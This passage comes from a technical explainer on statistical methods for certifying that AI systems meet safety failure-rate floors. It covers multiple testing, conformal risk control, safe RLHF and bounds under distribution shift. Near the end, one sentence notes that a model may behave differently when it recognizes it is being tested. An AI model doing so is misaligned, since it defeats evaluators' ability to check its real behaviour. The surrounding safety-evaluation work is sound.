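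In one experiment, the researchers predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% probability. A second experiment used five definitions of fairness. Two existing fairness methods each violated at least one, and only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five.

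This approach tests only the chosen candidate. If that candidate fails, the company has used up its test data and has nothing to release, even if another of the 20 would have passed.

### Testing every candidate

Learn then Test, the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, allows all 20 candidates to take the test:

1. Fix the list of N candidates before looking at any test results.
2. Calculate a p-value for each candidate. This is the highest probability with which a candidate that breaks the floor would do at least as well. After k failures in n prompts, it is Σ C(n, i) δⁱ (1 − δ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0 to k.
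3. Pass every candidate whose p-value is at most ε/N. This division is the Bonferroni correction, the simplest multiplicity correction.
4. Choose any candidate that passed, for any reason.

With probability at least 1 − ε, every candidate that passes meets the floor. Each unsafe candidate has at most an ε/N chance of passing, and there are at most N of them, so the chance that any of them passes is at most ε, however strongly their results are correlated. The guarantee therefore covers whichever passing candidate the company picks, even if it uses the same test data to pick the most useful one.

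With 20 candidates, ε/N is 0.25%. After n prompts with no failures, the p-value for a 1% floor is 0.99ⁿ, so the company needs 597 clean prompts. If all 20 candidates had failure rates just above 1% and their results were independent, the chance of at least one false pass would fall from 64% to 4.9%. One failure in 597 prompts would give a p-value of 1.7%, which is low enough to pass a candidate tested alone but not one of 20.

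The number of prompts depends on what the company wants to claim:

| Claim | Error probability per test | Clean prompts per category |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate, chosen in advance, meets all four floors | 5% | 299 |
| Whichever of the 20 candidates the company chooses meets all four floors | 0.25% | 597 |
| Every pass among the 80 candidate-category pairs is correct | 0.0625% | 735 |

Testing twenty times as many candidates takes only twice as many prompts, because the sample size grows with the logarithm of 1/ε. The candidates can also share prompts, so the company would have to write only 2,388 prompts for the four categories, but grade 47,760 answers.

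Learn then Test needs independent test cases and valid p-values. It also works for losses that aren't simply pass or fail, using p-values from inequalities for averages of bounded losses.

### Why four floors need no further correction

In the first two rows of the table, the company tests four categories without dividing ε by four. Suppose a candidate breaks the floor in D and meets the other three. The company will release it only if it passes in all four categories. It has at most a 0.25% chance of passing in D, and having to pass in A, B and C as well cannot raise that chance. If a candidate breaks several floors, the same reasoning applies to any one of them.

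Statisticians call this the intersection-union argument. Angelopoulos and colleagues apply it by assigning each candidate its largest p-value, so the category with the weakest evidence determines whether the candidate passes. Testing more candidates creates more chances of a false pass, while adding floors makes it harder for any candidate to pass.

The argument covers only the claim that one candidate meets every floor. The company might instead want to publish which candidates are safe in which categories, or send category A requests to one candidate and category D requests to another. An error in any one of the 80 results could then mislead it, so it needs 735 clean prompts per category.

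### Testing candidates in order

The Bonferroni correction makes each test very strict when there are thousands of candidates. Fixed sequence testing is an alternative. The developer orders the candidates before seeing the test data, tests them one at a time at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. It may then choose any candidate that passed.

This procedure does not require dividing ε among the candidates, because an unsafe candidate can pass only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, and that has at most a 5% chance of happening. The company therefore again needs only 299 clean prompts per category, but one unlucky failure early in the order ends testing for all later candidates. The developer can protect against this by starting at several places in the order and dividing ε among them. A more flexible version gives each candidate a share of ε and, when one passes,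 transfers its share to others that the developer named in advance.

A good order is essential, and Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, use part of the data to find one:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. On the first part, discard every candidate that another beats on all measures, such as risk and running cost. The remaining candidates form the Pareto frontier.
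3. On the same part, calculate p-values for the remaining candidates and put the lowest first. With several risks, use each candidate's largest p-value.
4. On the second part, test the candidates in this order at the full ε and stop at the first failure.
5. Among those that passed, choose the best on the measures that have no limit.

With one risk and one measure of usefulness, the frontier runs from the safest candidate to the most useful. The test moves towards more useful candidates as long as the evidence supports them. The guarantee is the same as for Learn then Test, provided the second part of the data consists of independent cases that did not influence the order.

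Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues applied Pareto testing to 6,480 ways of skipping parts of a language model to save computing. They limited the loss of accuracy compared with the full model and allowed a 10% chance of exceeding that limit. Across five text classification tasks, Pareto testing found settings that used less computing than those found by the other methods with a valid guarantee. On the task for which they report violations, methods that picked the best-looking setting, or tested without a multiplicity correction, broke the limit in more than 10% of trials. In another experiment, they also limited the loss of accuracy in the worst class to 15 percentage points. The limit on the average loss determined the choice of setting when it was strict, but as they relaxed it, the worst-class limit determined the choice instead.

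With only 20 candidates, ordering them would gain the company little. It would save 298 prompts per category on the test itself but need to spend some or all of them on finding the order. With 6,480 candidates, the Bonferroni correction would require 1,172 clean prompts per category, so good ordering could save far more.

### Limits that hold only on average

*CARE* limits hallucinations with conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). This rule needs less data because its guarantee holds only on average. Suppose the company has settled on one assistant and adds a filter with adjustable strictness. To meet a 1% limit, it needs only 99 prompts without a harmful answer. The rule counts one extra case as a failure, which gives (0 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 1%.

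The risk of the filter the company ends up with can be higher. If the strictness can be set finely enough, 37% of the possible sets of 99 prompts lead to a filter with a risk above 1%, and 5% lead to one above 3%. The same paper reports this kind of variation in an experiment with a system that outlines polyps in medical images. The researchers adjusted the system to miss at most 10% of the polyp area on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%, although some of that spread is noise from the images used for checking.

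An average guarantee may still suit a company that calibrates separate filters for hundreds of hospitals and cares about the total harm across them.

The rule also needs losses that never rise as the setting gets stricter, and the 20 candidates have no such order. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this property, the same rule can produce an expected loss arbitrarily close to the worst possible. They restore the guarantee by replacing each case's loss at a given setting with its highest loss at that setting or any stricter one. This makes the rule very cautious unless the losses were already almost in order.

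Later work looks for less conservative repairs. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair, which adjusts each case's loss, with one that adjusts the average loss. Adjusting the average gives a lower curve, but the method compares that curve directly with the limit, without allowing for the finite sample. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof ultimately depends on stability, meaning that adding one case to the data has little effect on the risk of the chosen setting. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) deals with systems that choose actions, where a more cautious setting may also fail to reduce the expected loss.

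### Certifying clinical recommendations

The November 2026 work of Li and Yu on medical images shows what a corrected release test looks like with real data. Their software starts with a classifier that gives a probability for each diagnosis. For each image it returns a set S of possible diagnoses and an action a(S), choosing the set that minimizes

ρ(S) − β p(S) + γ p(severe) × [1 if a(S) would be harmful in a severe case, otherwise 0].

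Here ρ(S) is a cautious estimate of the loss from the action, and β rewards sets that probably contain the true diagnosis. The last term penalizes an action such as routine follow-up when the classifier's output suggests that the case may be severe. Each pair of values for β and γ is a candidate. There were 2,394 candidates for COVID-19 chest X-rays, 336 for photographs of skin lesions and 126 for images of the retina.

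The researchers split the calibration data into three equal parts. They used the first to fix the list of candidates, the second to test whether each candidate's sets contained the true diagnosis at least 95% of the time, and the third to count harmful recommendations in severe cases. With M candidates and G safety groups, counting all severe cases together as one group, each test had an error probability of

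ε / [M(1 + G)].

For the X-rays this is about four in a million. The correction includes the groups because Li and Yu make a separate claim about each one. They then chose the cheapest candidate whose Clopper–Pearson bounds passed for diagnoses and for severe cases as a whole.

| Cases | Severe cases available | Clean cases needed, 1% limit | Clean cases needed, 5% limit | Result at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
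| COVID-19 X-rays | 366 | 1,233 | 242 | Certified |
| Skin lesions, all severe | 344 | 1,015 | 199 | Certified |
| Melanoma only | 302 | 1,015 | 199 | Certified |
| Squamous-cell carcinoma only | 42 | 1,015 | 199 | Refused |
| Retina images | 65 | 918 | 180 | Not certified |

No claim passed at 1%. The severe-error rate of 0.54% on the X-rays is an observed average over ten random splits of the calibration data, but the certified upper bound for those patients is 5%. When no candidate could pass, the software still selected one and reported its observed results, labeled as descriptive.

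For squamous-cell carcinoma, zero errors in 42 cases gave an upper bound of 21.6%, partly because there were many candidates. Even a single candidate tested alone would have had a bound of 6.9%, above the 5% limit, and would have needed 59 cases without an error to get below it. For the retina images, zero errors in 65 severe cases gave a bound of 13.2%. Without the correction for selection, the bound would have been 4.5%, which is below the limit.

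The researchers also tried shortening the list of candidates before the test. Keeping only one X-ray candidate reduced the number of error-free cases needed for a 1% bound from 1,233 to 459. That candidate made four errors in the 366 cases, while the one chosen from the full list made two. The shortlisted candidate still had a lower upper bound on its error rate, 3.1% compared with 4.7%, because the correction for selection was much smaller.

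The method's average modelled cost on the X-rays was 1.181, still much lower than the 2.935 for always taking the safest action. That simple rule did better on the other two datasets. On skin lesions, it caused no severe errors and had an average modelled cost of 1.249, while the method had an error rate of 0.66% and a modelled cost of 1.530. On the retina images, neither made errors, and the simple rule again had the lower modelled cost. The rule does not provide a set of possible diagnoses, but a hospital that only needs a recommendation might prefer it.

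Experts set the costs by judgement, and their choices affect safety as well as price. When Li and Yu halved the costs of harmful actions in severe X-ray cases, the observed error rate rose to 3.05%. All the results come from past images with known diagnoses, so they don't show what would happen to patients if doctors could overrule the software.

### Training from human feedback

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers with high predicted rewards. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, turn this into a Seldonian algorithm. They train a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of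 harm. On one part of the prompts, they then train the language model to maximize reward while keeping

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ,

where τ (tau) is the highest acceptable average cost. They make K larger than an ordinary confidence bound would require, because training checks the same prompts again and again and can become overconfident. A t-test on the other part of the prompts then decides whether to return the model or "No Solution Found".

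In 30 trials with a small language model, 1,000 training prompts and a permitted error probability of 10%, the algorithm never returned an unsafe model. This is consistent with the guarantee, but 30 trials without an error can only show with 95% confidence that the error probability is below 9.5%. Even that bound assumes the trials were independent, although they resampled the same data. Every model passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test detects unsafe models.

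The researchers compared their method with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits average cost without a margin or a final test. They ran each method once at each threshold. Both produced safe models at the three more lenient thresholds, but only the new method did at the two strictest. GPT-4 judged the new model less harmful on 46 of 100 new prompts and more harmful on 29. It judged the model more helpful on 55 and less helpful on 30.

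The guarantee is weaker than a safety floor because it limits an average score, so a model could offset a few very harmful answers with many especially harmless ones. The threshold of zero is also hard to interpret because the cost model learns only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt would fit those comparisons equally well. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it, but Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out.

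### Bounds on the whole range of outcomes

The procedures so far need a limit that somebody chose in advance. If the outcome is a severity score, the company may prefer to see how often each level of severity occurs before it decides what to accept. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation*, provide a band around the whole distribution of outcomes, which remains valid after the developer has used the same data to select some of the models. The band extends above and below the observed distribution by

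w = √(ln(2/q) / 2n),

where n is the number of cases. For one model chosen in advance, q is simply ε. After selection, the method uses a smaller q, which it derives from e-values, a measure of evidence that tolerates later decisions about which results to examine.

The correction is large when the company selects few of its models. If it picks one of 20 candidates and sets ε at 5%, q is about 0.0001, versus 0.0025 under the Bonferroni correction. With 600 prompts, w is 9.1 percentage points under the new method and 7.5 under Bonferroni. Choosing the candidate on half the prompts and building the band on the other half gives 7.8. All three bands are far too wide to check a 1% failure rate, though the paper also describes a version whose width varies along the distribution.

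The method works better when many models are selected. In a simulation that kept 1,000 of 2,000 models, a Bonferroni band would have been about 28% wider. But the method's guarantee only limits the average share of selected models whose bands are wrong, so with an error level of 10%, around 100 of the 1,000 bands could be wrong. If the developer then picks the model with the best-looking band, that is a second selection, and the guarantee does not limit the chance that this model's band is wrong.

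Farzaneh and Simeone also tested 43 ways of getting a language model to write database queries and kept 30. Their method guaranteed better results than splitting the data did. But the splits they tried left only 20% to 40% of the data for the bands, and their formula implies that splitting would have produced narrower bands if they had left more than about 50%.

### Trying again after a failure

Suppose all 20 candidates fail and the company's engineers train 20 more. If they test the new ones at 0.25% each with fresh prompts, and all 40 candidates are just above the limit, the chance of at least one false pass over both rounds is nearly 10%. Reusing the old prompts is worse, because the engineers know which prompts caused failures and can train on them. A new candidate could then pass every old prompt and still be unsafe on others, and correcting for the number of candidates can't fix that.

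The company should plan for a second attempt. If it allots a 2.5% error probability to each round and draws new prompts for the second, it needs 666 clean prompts per category in each round. The overall error probability then stays within 5%, and the engineers can use everything they learned from the first round. Without such a plan, the company can still run another test, but it has to report the sum of the error probabilities. An open-ended series of updates requires a different way of dividing the 5%.

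### Good systems that fail

Candidate Y has a failure rate of 0.5%, so it has only a 5% chance of completing 597 prompts in one category without a failure, and about a 1 in 160,000 chance of doing so in all four categories. A test that rejects almost every good candidate protects users from new faults but also deprives them of improvements.

As with a single candidate, a longer test that allows some failures would help. With about 6,120 prompts per category and up to 40 failures, Y would pass all four floors 84% of the time. If the company had picked Y in advance, about 3,260 prompts and up to 23 failures would give the same chance. Selection therefore accounts for almost half of the testing, and most of the rest is needed because Y is so close to the limit. Even as one of 20, a candidate with a failure rate of 0.1% would have an 87% chance of passing all four floors with 1,200 prompts per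 category and three failures allowed, so making a candidate safer can take less work than proving that a marginal one is safe enough.

Some close results would take far more data to settle than a study has. In *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens*, Bi, Pinilla and Zhu (2026) tested a rule for deciding which chemical compounds deserved extra microscope images. They required an upper bound of at most 35% on the share of the rule's choices that were unnecessary. The observed share was 34.6% of 595 choices, but the upper bound was 38.0%, so they kept the existing plan even though the rule met all six other criteria. At the same observed rate, bringing the bound below 35% would have taken roughly 43,000 choices. The rule may have been good enough, but the data could not show that it was. Bi and colleagues say that a revised rule will need new held-out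 data.

### Passing on the wrong measure

A valid test can still pass a harmful model if it measures harm badly. The algorithm of Chittepu and colleagues guarantees low average scores from a cost model, but this guarantee does not cover harms that the cost model misses. The GPT-4 comparisons provide a second check, but GPT-4 is also an automated judge and can also miss harms. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

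One response is to account for the judge's errors in the test, as *Noisy but Valid* does. The paper proves that such a test is more likely to pass a safe model than a test on the human-labelled answers alone, provided the judge is accurate enough. If the judge is poor, the company does better to use the human labels alone.

The company can also use one measure to choose a candidate and another to test it. An automated grader can compare all 20 candidates on one set of prompts, since a mistake at that stage affects only which candidate reaches the release test. People can then grade the chosen candidate's answers to new prompts. With the minimum of 299 answers per category, they would read 1,196 answers instead of 47,760.

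## Whether a floor holds when the inputs change

A release test draws its prompts from one population, and its guarantee covers only that population. After release, the assistant may attract new customers or launch in another country, which can change the inputs. If the mix of groups shifts, a safety floor still holds without further testing. If the cases within a group change, the floor holds only under an assumption about how much they change. If users send kinds of requests that no test included, the test results alone give no protection.

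### A different mix of groups

Suppose a candidate meets the floor in every group, and the groups' shares of traffic change from w_g to w′_g. The new average risk is

r′ = Σ w′_g R_g ≤ Σ w′_g δ_g ≤ max δ_g.

The first inequality holds because R_g ≤ δ_g in each group, and the second because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. The separate floors still hold because no R_g depends on the shares. The company therefore doesn't have to predict the new mix. Its 5% error probability doesn't grow, because one correct set of test results covers every possible mix at once.

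If category D grows from 1% to 20% of traffic, candidate X's average risk rises from 0.18% to

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 8% = 1.68%,

while Y's stays at 0.5%. X's average passes 1% once D makes up about 11.4% of traffic. A test on pooled traffic would have given little warning, since X has a 59% chance of getting through 299 prompts in the original proportions without a failure.

*PromptShift-CRC* (2026) shows the same problem with a real language model. In its experiment, GPT-2, a small model, continued prompts with known toxicity ratings, and each continuation was scored for toxicity from 0 to 1. For the least toxic quarter of prompts, 90% of continuations scored below 0.004. For the most toxic quarter, 90% scored below 0.583. A bound calibrated once to cover 90% of continuations failed 14.4% of the time after the mix of prompts changed. Recalibrating on a moving window of recent data reduced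 that to 11.4%, still above the intended 10%.

The proof covers only changes in the mix of groups on the company's list. Salem and colleagues, who set a separate confidence threshold for each group of questions, found that their method's success depended on the choice of groups. When they stopped separating science questions by difficulty, the system exceeded its error limit in about 11% of trials, as often as with a single threshold for all questions. If the groups don't separate questions by difficulty, a rise in hard questions is a change within a group, and the proof no longer applies.

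### Different cases within a group

Let T(x) be the share of prompt x among the requests in D that the company tested, and U(x) its share among the requests in D that users send. As before, p(x) is the probability that the candidate fails on x. The density ratio γ(x) = U(x)/T(x) measures how much more common x has become. If this ratio is at most Γ (capital gamma) for every prompt, then

R_U = Σ U(x) p(x) = Σ γ(x) T(x) p(x) ≤ Γ Σ T(x) p(x) = Γ R_T.

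If no kind of case becomes more than Γ times as common, the risk rises by at most a factor of Γ. This assumes that p(x) stays the same, which requires the same model, the same settings and the same definition of a failure.

With Γ = 5, the company has to certify a failure rate of 0.2% to be sure of at most 1% in use. That takes 1,497 prompts without a failure instead of 299, or 2,993 instead of 597 if it is choosing among 20 candidates. Candidate Y, with a true failure rate of 0.5%, would almost certainly fail such a test. Its rate in use would stay within 1% only if the ratio were 2 or less.

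The risk rises by the full factor Γ only when the prompts that become more common are exactly the ones on which the candidate fails. If Y failed on 0.5% of tries at every prompt, changing the mix of prompts would not change its risk. The highest possible risk for a given Γ is the conditional value at risk of p(x), which is its average over the worst 1/Γ of cases (the worst fifth when Γ = 5). A company that has tried each prompt many times can estimate this value, which may be well below five times the overall average.

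The increase could be large in medical imaging. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognize a collapsed lung partly from the chest tube that doctors insert after diagnosing one. Suppose that 90% of the patients in the test already had a tube, and that the model missed 1% of patients with a tube and 30% of those without. Its overall miss rate would be 3.9%. In a clinic that sees only undiagnosed patients, the share without a tube would rise tenfold, from 10% to 100%, and the miss rate would be 30%. The bound with Γ = 10 is 39%, so it holds, but it is too high to reassure a hospital.

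Γ is hard to choose because the limit has to hold for every kind of prompt, however narrow. If a way of phrasing a harmful request spreads online and goes from one prompt in 100,000 to one in 1,000, its ratio is 100. Allowing for that would require testing 29,956 prompts without a failure. Test data cannot show which phrasing will spread, so choosing Γ always depends partly on judgement about the future.

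### Reweighting to a known population

A company that has a sample of the new requests doesn't have to assume the worst case, even if it has no graded answers to them. It can weight each graded test result by γ(x), because the average of γ(x)p(x) over the tested population equals R_U. Suppose 90% of the test prompts in D were in English, but only half of the requests in a new country will be. Each English prompt then gets a weight of 0.56, and every other prompt gets a weight of 5.

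Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because a few results count for a lot. The effective sample size is roughly (Σγ)²/Σγ², so the 1,000 prompts in this example give about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* adds that cutting off the largest weights generally biases the estimate, and that a guarantee based on estimated weights has to allow for errors in them.

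For ordinary text, nobody knows the true ratio. Developers estimate it from a numerical summary of each prompt, which can leave out whatever makes the new prompts harder. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, tested this by reweighting GPT-4.1's results on competition mathematics problems to predict its performance on two altered versions, one with superficial changes such as different numbers and one with changes to the underlying logic. The predictions were too optimistic for both, and more so for the problems with altered logic. Weights computed with older language models such as BERT hardly corrected anything, because those models barely distinguished the original problems from those with altered logic.

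Lin and colleagues respond with a worst-case bound:

loss on new data ≤ reweighted estimate + κσν.

Here σ² is the mean squared error of a model that predicts the loss, ν² is the average squared density ratio, and κ (kappa) combines three measures of how strongly the omitted information affects the result. Determining κ requires labels from the new population. As κ rose, the bound eventually met GPT-4.1's true performance, but the researchers needed the true answers to find that point, so the experiment doesn't show that someone could have chosen the right κ in advance. The researchers suggest estimating a plausible value by hiding some known features and measuring how much difference that makes.

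*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on knowing the weights. It studies systems that may decline questions but must answer at least a given share of the new ones and keep the error rate among their answers within a limit. The available data are graded cases from the old population and ungraded cases from the new one. The ungraded cases are enough to check the share answered, because you can see whether a system answered a question without knowing the right answer.

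If the developer knows only an upper limit on the density ratio, no valid procedure can be relied on to certify every system that comfortably meets both requirements, even with unlimited data. The Γ-fold bound is consistent with this proven result, since it remains valid but rejects many systems that would meet the floor.

Their practical method divides the cases into cells in advance and assumes that all cases within a cell have the same ratio. It then tightens the error test to allow for mistakes in the estimated ratios. The researchers compared several methods in 1,024 simulated settings:

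| Method | Settings certified |
|---|---|
| Exact weights | 583 |
| Weights estimated by cell | 8 |
| Worst case over a set of populations | 0 |

None of these certificates was wrong. A plug-in method without a formal guarantee had statistically significant violations in 662 settings. Accounting for uncertainty in the weights therefore eliminated nearly all of the certificates, but ignoring it made the results unreliable.

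The method also issued no certificate for a question-answering system that moved from Wikipedia passages to news articles. A later analysis suggested that no threshold would have met both requirements, in which case more data would not have helped. In another simulation, Liu and colleagues made the harder cases within each cell more common. The method issued false certificates and could not detect the problem. Lin and colleagues found the same weakness with real text.

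A developer does know the ratio in one situation, when it changes the model but users send the same prompts. It can then calculate how likely the old and new models are to write any given answer. *Conformal Policy Control* uses these probabilities to estimate a new model's risk from graded answers by an older, safe one. It then limits how much more likely the new model can be than the old one to give any answer, and enforces the limit by generating answers and rejecting some of them. The method assumes the world outside the model stays the same, so it offers no protection if the prompts change too.

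### Worst cases over a set of populations

When nobody can name the new population, a developer can ask for the highest risk in any population within a certain distance of the tested one. One family of distances, the f-divergences, averages a function of the density ratio,

D_f = Σ T(x) f(γ(x)),

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Total variation uses |γ − 1|/2 and equals the share of requests that would have to change to turn one population into the other. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses γ ln γ, and the chi-square divergence (χ²) uses (γ − 1)². Two of the resulting bounds have simple forms:

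R_U ≤ R_T + total variation,

R_U ≤ R_T + √(χ² R_T (1 − R_T)).

The table shows what the company would have to certify in testing to guarantee a 1% floor under different limits on the change.

| Limit on the change in D | Failure rate to certify | Prompts without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1% | 299 |
| Total variation of 0.5% | 0.5% | 598 |
| No prompt more than 5 times as common | 0.2% | 1,497 |
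| KL divergence of 0.01 | 0.16% | about 1,900 |
| Chi-square divergence of 1 | 0.0098% | about 30,500 |
| Total variation of 1% or more | impossible | none is enough |

The rows describe different kinds of change, so the table doesn't rank the measures, but it does show how quickly they become useless for rare failures. Total variation can't support a 1% floor if even 1% of the requests may be different. A chi-square divergence of 1 allows a kind of prompt to go from one in 10,000 to one in 100. If the candidate fails on all such prompts, its risk rises from 0.01% to 1%. Limiting the density ratio also limits the KL and chi-square divergences, but not vice versa.

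The KL and chi-square divergences are both infinite if users send any input that had no chance of appearing in the test. A set of populations defined by a bound on either divergence can therefore allow for changes in how common the test's inputs are, but not for new inputs.

The Wasserstein distance does allow new cases, provided they are close to old ones. It needs a measure of distance between prompts. W is then the smallest average distance by which the tested prompts would have to move to become the prompts that users send. If the probability of failure changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

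R_U ≤ R_T + L × W.

The proof pairs each prompt in use with the tested prompt it moved from. Their failure probabilities differ by at most L times the distance between the prompts, and averaging over all pairs gives the bound. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) computes L from a model's parameters or with verification software, and uses an upper confidence bound for W. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) derives a similar penalty for a detector of AI-written text, whose two error rates can both rise with the size of the shift.

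The assumption about L is hard to defend for a language model. Angell and colleagues raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer from almost zero to 19% by paraphrasing a prompt. If unrelated prompts are a distance of 1 apart and this paraphrase is 0.1 from the original, L must be at least 1.9. For Y, whose failure rate is half the limit, the bound would then guarantee the floor only up to W = 0.0026, which users would exceed by changing 3% of their prompts as much as this paraphrase changed the original. One sensitive prompt is enough to make L large, even if the model is stable on all the others.

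A developer can make a system less sensitive to small changes in its input by adding randomness. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this with safety detectors, which classify prompts as harmful or safe, in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. They replace some of a prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, run the detector on many such versions and average its verdicts. Two prompts that differ in only a few tokens produce many of the same versions, so their averages can't be far apart. This guarantee covers every prompt within a certain number of token changes and requires no assumptions about the detector.

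The guarantee for a detector based on GPT-4o covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens on harmful prompts from AdvBench. Most paraphrases change more tokens than that, so the guarantee is sound but covers too few rewordings to support a floor for a new population of users.

### Experiments with changes inside a group

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, measured how much a change within one small group can affect an image classifier. They trained classifiers to recognize blond hair in a dataset of celebrity photos in which few of the blond people are men. In an altered version of the dataset, the blond men never wore glasses in the training photos and always wore them in the test photos. All the methods they compared on this version use group labels to protect the group on which the classifier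 performs worst. One of them, Group DRO, trains mainly on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

| Training method | Worst group, original | Worst group, altered | Average, original | Average, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDE | 91.0% | 56.3% | 92.0% | 91.6% |
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| LISA | 89.3% | 60.6% | 92.4% | 92.1% |
| DFR | 80.7% | 50.3% | 90.6% | 90.5% |
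| Jo and colleagues | 90.4% | 72.1% | 92.7% | 91.3% |

PDE had the best worst-group accuracy on the original data, but it lost almost 35 percentage points when the inputs changed. Average accuracy hardly changed, because blond men are only about 1% of the photos. PDE's result had a standard deviation of 11 points over three runs, so the exact size of its drop is uncertain. All five methods lost at least 18 points of worst-group accuracy.

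No limit on the density ratio would have covered this change, because none of the blond men wore glasses in the original photos and all of them did in the new ones. Jo and colleagues instead limit the change by Wasserstein distance. During training, they let each example move a short way within the network's internal representation to wherever the loss is highest, with longer moves allowed in smaller groups. Their method lost less accuracy than the others, but its error rate in the worst group still nearly tripled, from 9.6% to 27.9%. The method makes a classifier more robust but doesn't guarantee any particular failure rate on real photos with glasses.

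The effect was smaller in a version of Waterbirds where the waterbirds over land were ducks and similar birds in training and seabirds in the test. With corrected species labels, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell by about 2 points, from 94.1% to 91.7%. It had seemed to rise from 90.6% because the original dataset contains mislabelled species. The same kind of change can thus be nearly harmless or disastrous, depending on whether the model relied on what changed. These are image classifiers, and the researchers note that such experiments are harder to set up with text, which seldom comes with labels for features like glasses.

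### Testing again on the new population

If the company can collect requests from the new population and grade the answers, it doesn't need any of these bounds. Testing 299 fresh prompts in D without a failure supports the 1% floor there, however the new requests relate to the old ones. Γ = 5 would require five times as much testing.

Part of Li and Yu's study tested this approach on a classifier for diabetic eye disease. The classifier came from EyePACS, a collection of retinal photographs, and they recalibrated their software on photographs from a different source, the Asia Pacific Tele-Ophthalmology Society. The 65 severe cases available for the safety check were too few to certify even a 5% limit.

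The recalibrated software was also less informative, returning an average of 4.35 of the five possible disease grades per image. A doctor would have learned little from such a list. Recalibration can restore a guarantee by making a system so cautious that it is barely useful, and a floor that limits only harm would not reveal the problem.

Any such guarantee applies to only one population. Li and Yu's guarantee covers severe cases in the proportions found in the calibration data, and they say a new assessment is needed if the disease becomes more or less common or if a clinic's practices change. They propose that hospitals run a silent trial, in which the software processes real patients' images but its recommendations aren't yet used in care. The company could similarly run its assistant on requests from a new country without sending the answers to anyone. Salem and colleagues report that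 after the style of the prompts changed, recalibrating on the new data restored their error limits.

### Cases that no test covered

Two candidates can behave identically on every prompt the company could have drawn for its test, yet on a new kind of request one is always safe and the other always fails. Their test results follow the same distribution, so any rule based on those results will pass the unsafe candidate as often as the safe one. More test prompts or a better formula can't separate them. A bound for the new requests needs an assumption that links them to the old ones, such as the smoothness assumption behind the Wasserstein bound.

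Without such an assumption, the company has to count every new request as a possible failure. If new kinds of request make up a share h of the traffic in D, and the rest is unchanged, then

R_U ≤ (1 − h) R_T + h.

For Y, this stays within 1% only while h is below about 0.5%.

Cases that are merely rare in testing cause almost the same problem. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that developers tested mostly in good weather and sold to someone in a snowy region. Let t be the share of such cases in the test population, u their share in use, and G the difference between the failure rates on these cases and on all others. After n random tests, any estimate of the risk in use will, for some models, be wrong by an average of at least

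(uG/4)(1 − t)ⁿ.

Suppose one test prompt in 10,000 is of a certain kind, but such prompts make up 20% of requests after release, and a model may fail on all of them or none. With 299 tests, the average error is at least 4.9 percentage points, nearly five times the company's limit. The company would need about 30,000 random test prompts for a 95% chance of drawing at least one of that kind.

This result applies to testers who draw prompts at random without knowing what to look for. Someone who thinks of snow can test the car in snow, and the company can treat any kind of request it can describe as a group with its own floor. Methods such as OODSelect can suggest groups, but only from data already collected. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested, as OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment*, so even test prompts identical to real ones may not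 reveal how it will behave in use.

The company can also keep h small by restricting who uses the assistant and for what. Suppose 5% of the requests in D would be in a language the company never tested, and a filter blocks 95% of these. The ones that get through would make up about 0.26% of the requests the assistant answers in D, and Y's risk there would be at most 0.76%. The company can check the filter on ordinary text in that language without grading any answers for harm. The floor for D would hold, but it would not protect the people whose requests get past the filter, since the assistant might fail on all of those requests.

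## Detecting a broken floor after release

A bound calculated before release depends on a guess about how the inputs will change. After release, the company can estimate the actual failure rate by having people grade some of the assistant's answers. Suppose it has released candidate Y, draws answers at random from category D, and wants an alarm if the failure rate there rises above 1%. The release test limited ε, the chance of passing an unsafe candidate, whereas a monitor limits α (alpha), the chance of an alarm while the floor still holds. The company sets α at 5%.

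### Why weekly tests raise false alarms

The company could run an ordinary statistical test every week on that week's answers, with a 5% chance of a false alarm for a system exactly at the limit. If the system stays at the limit, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^14 = 51% after 14 weeks and 93% after a year, and it approaches 100% as the tests continue.

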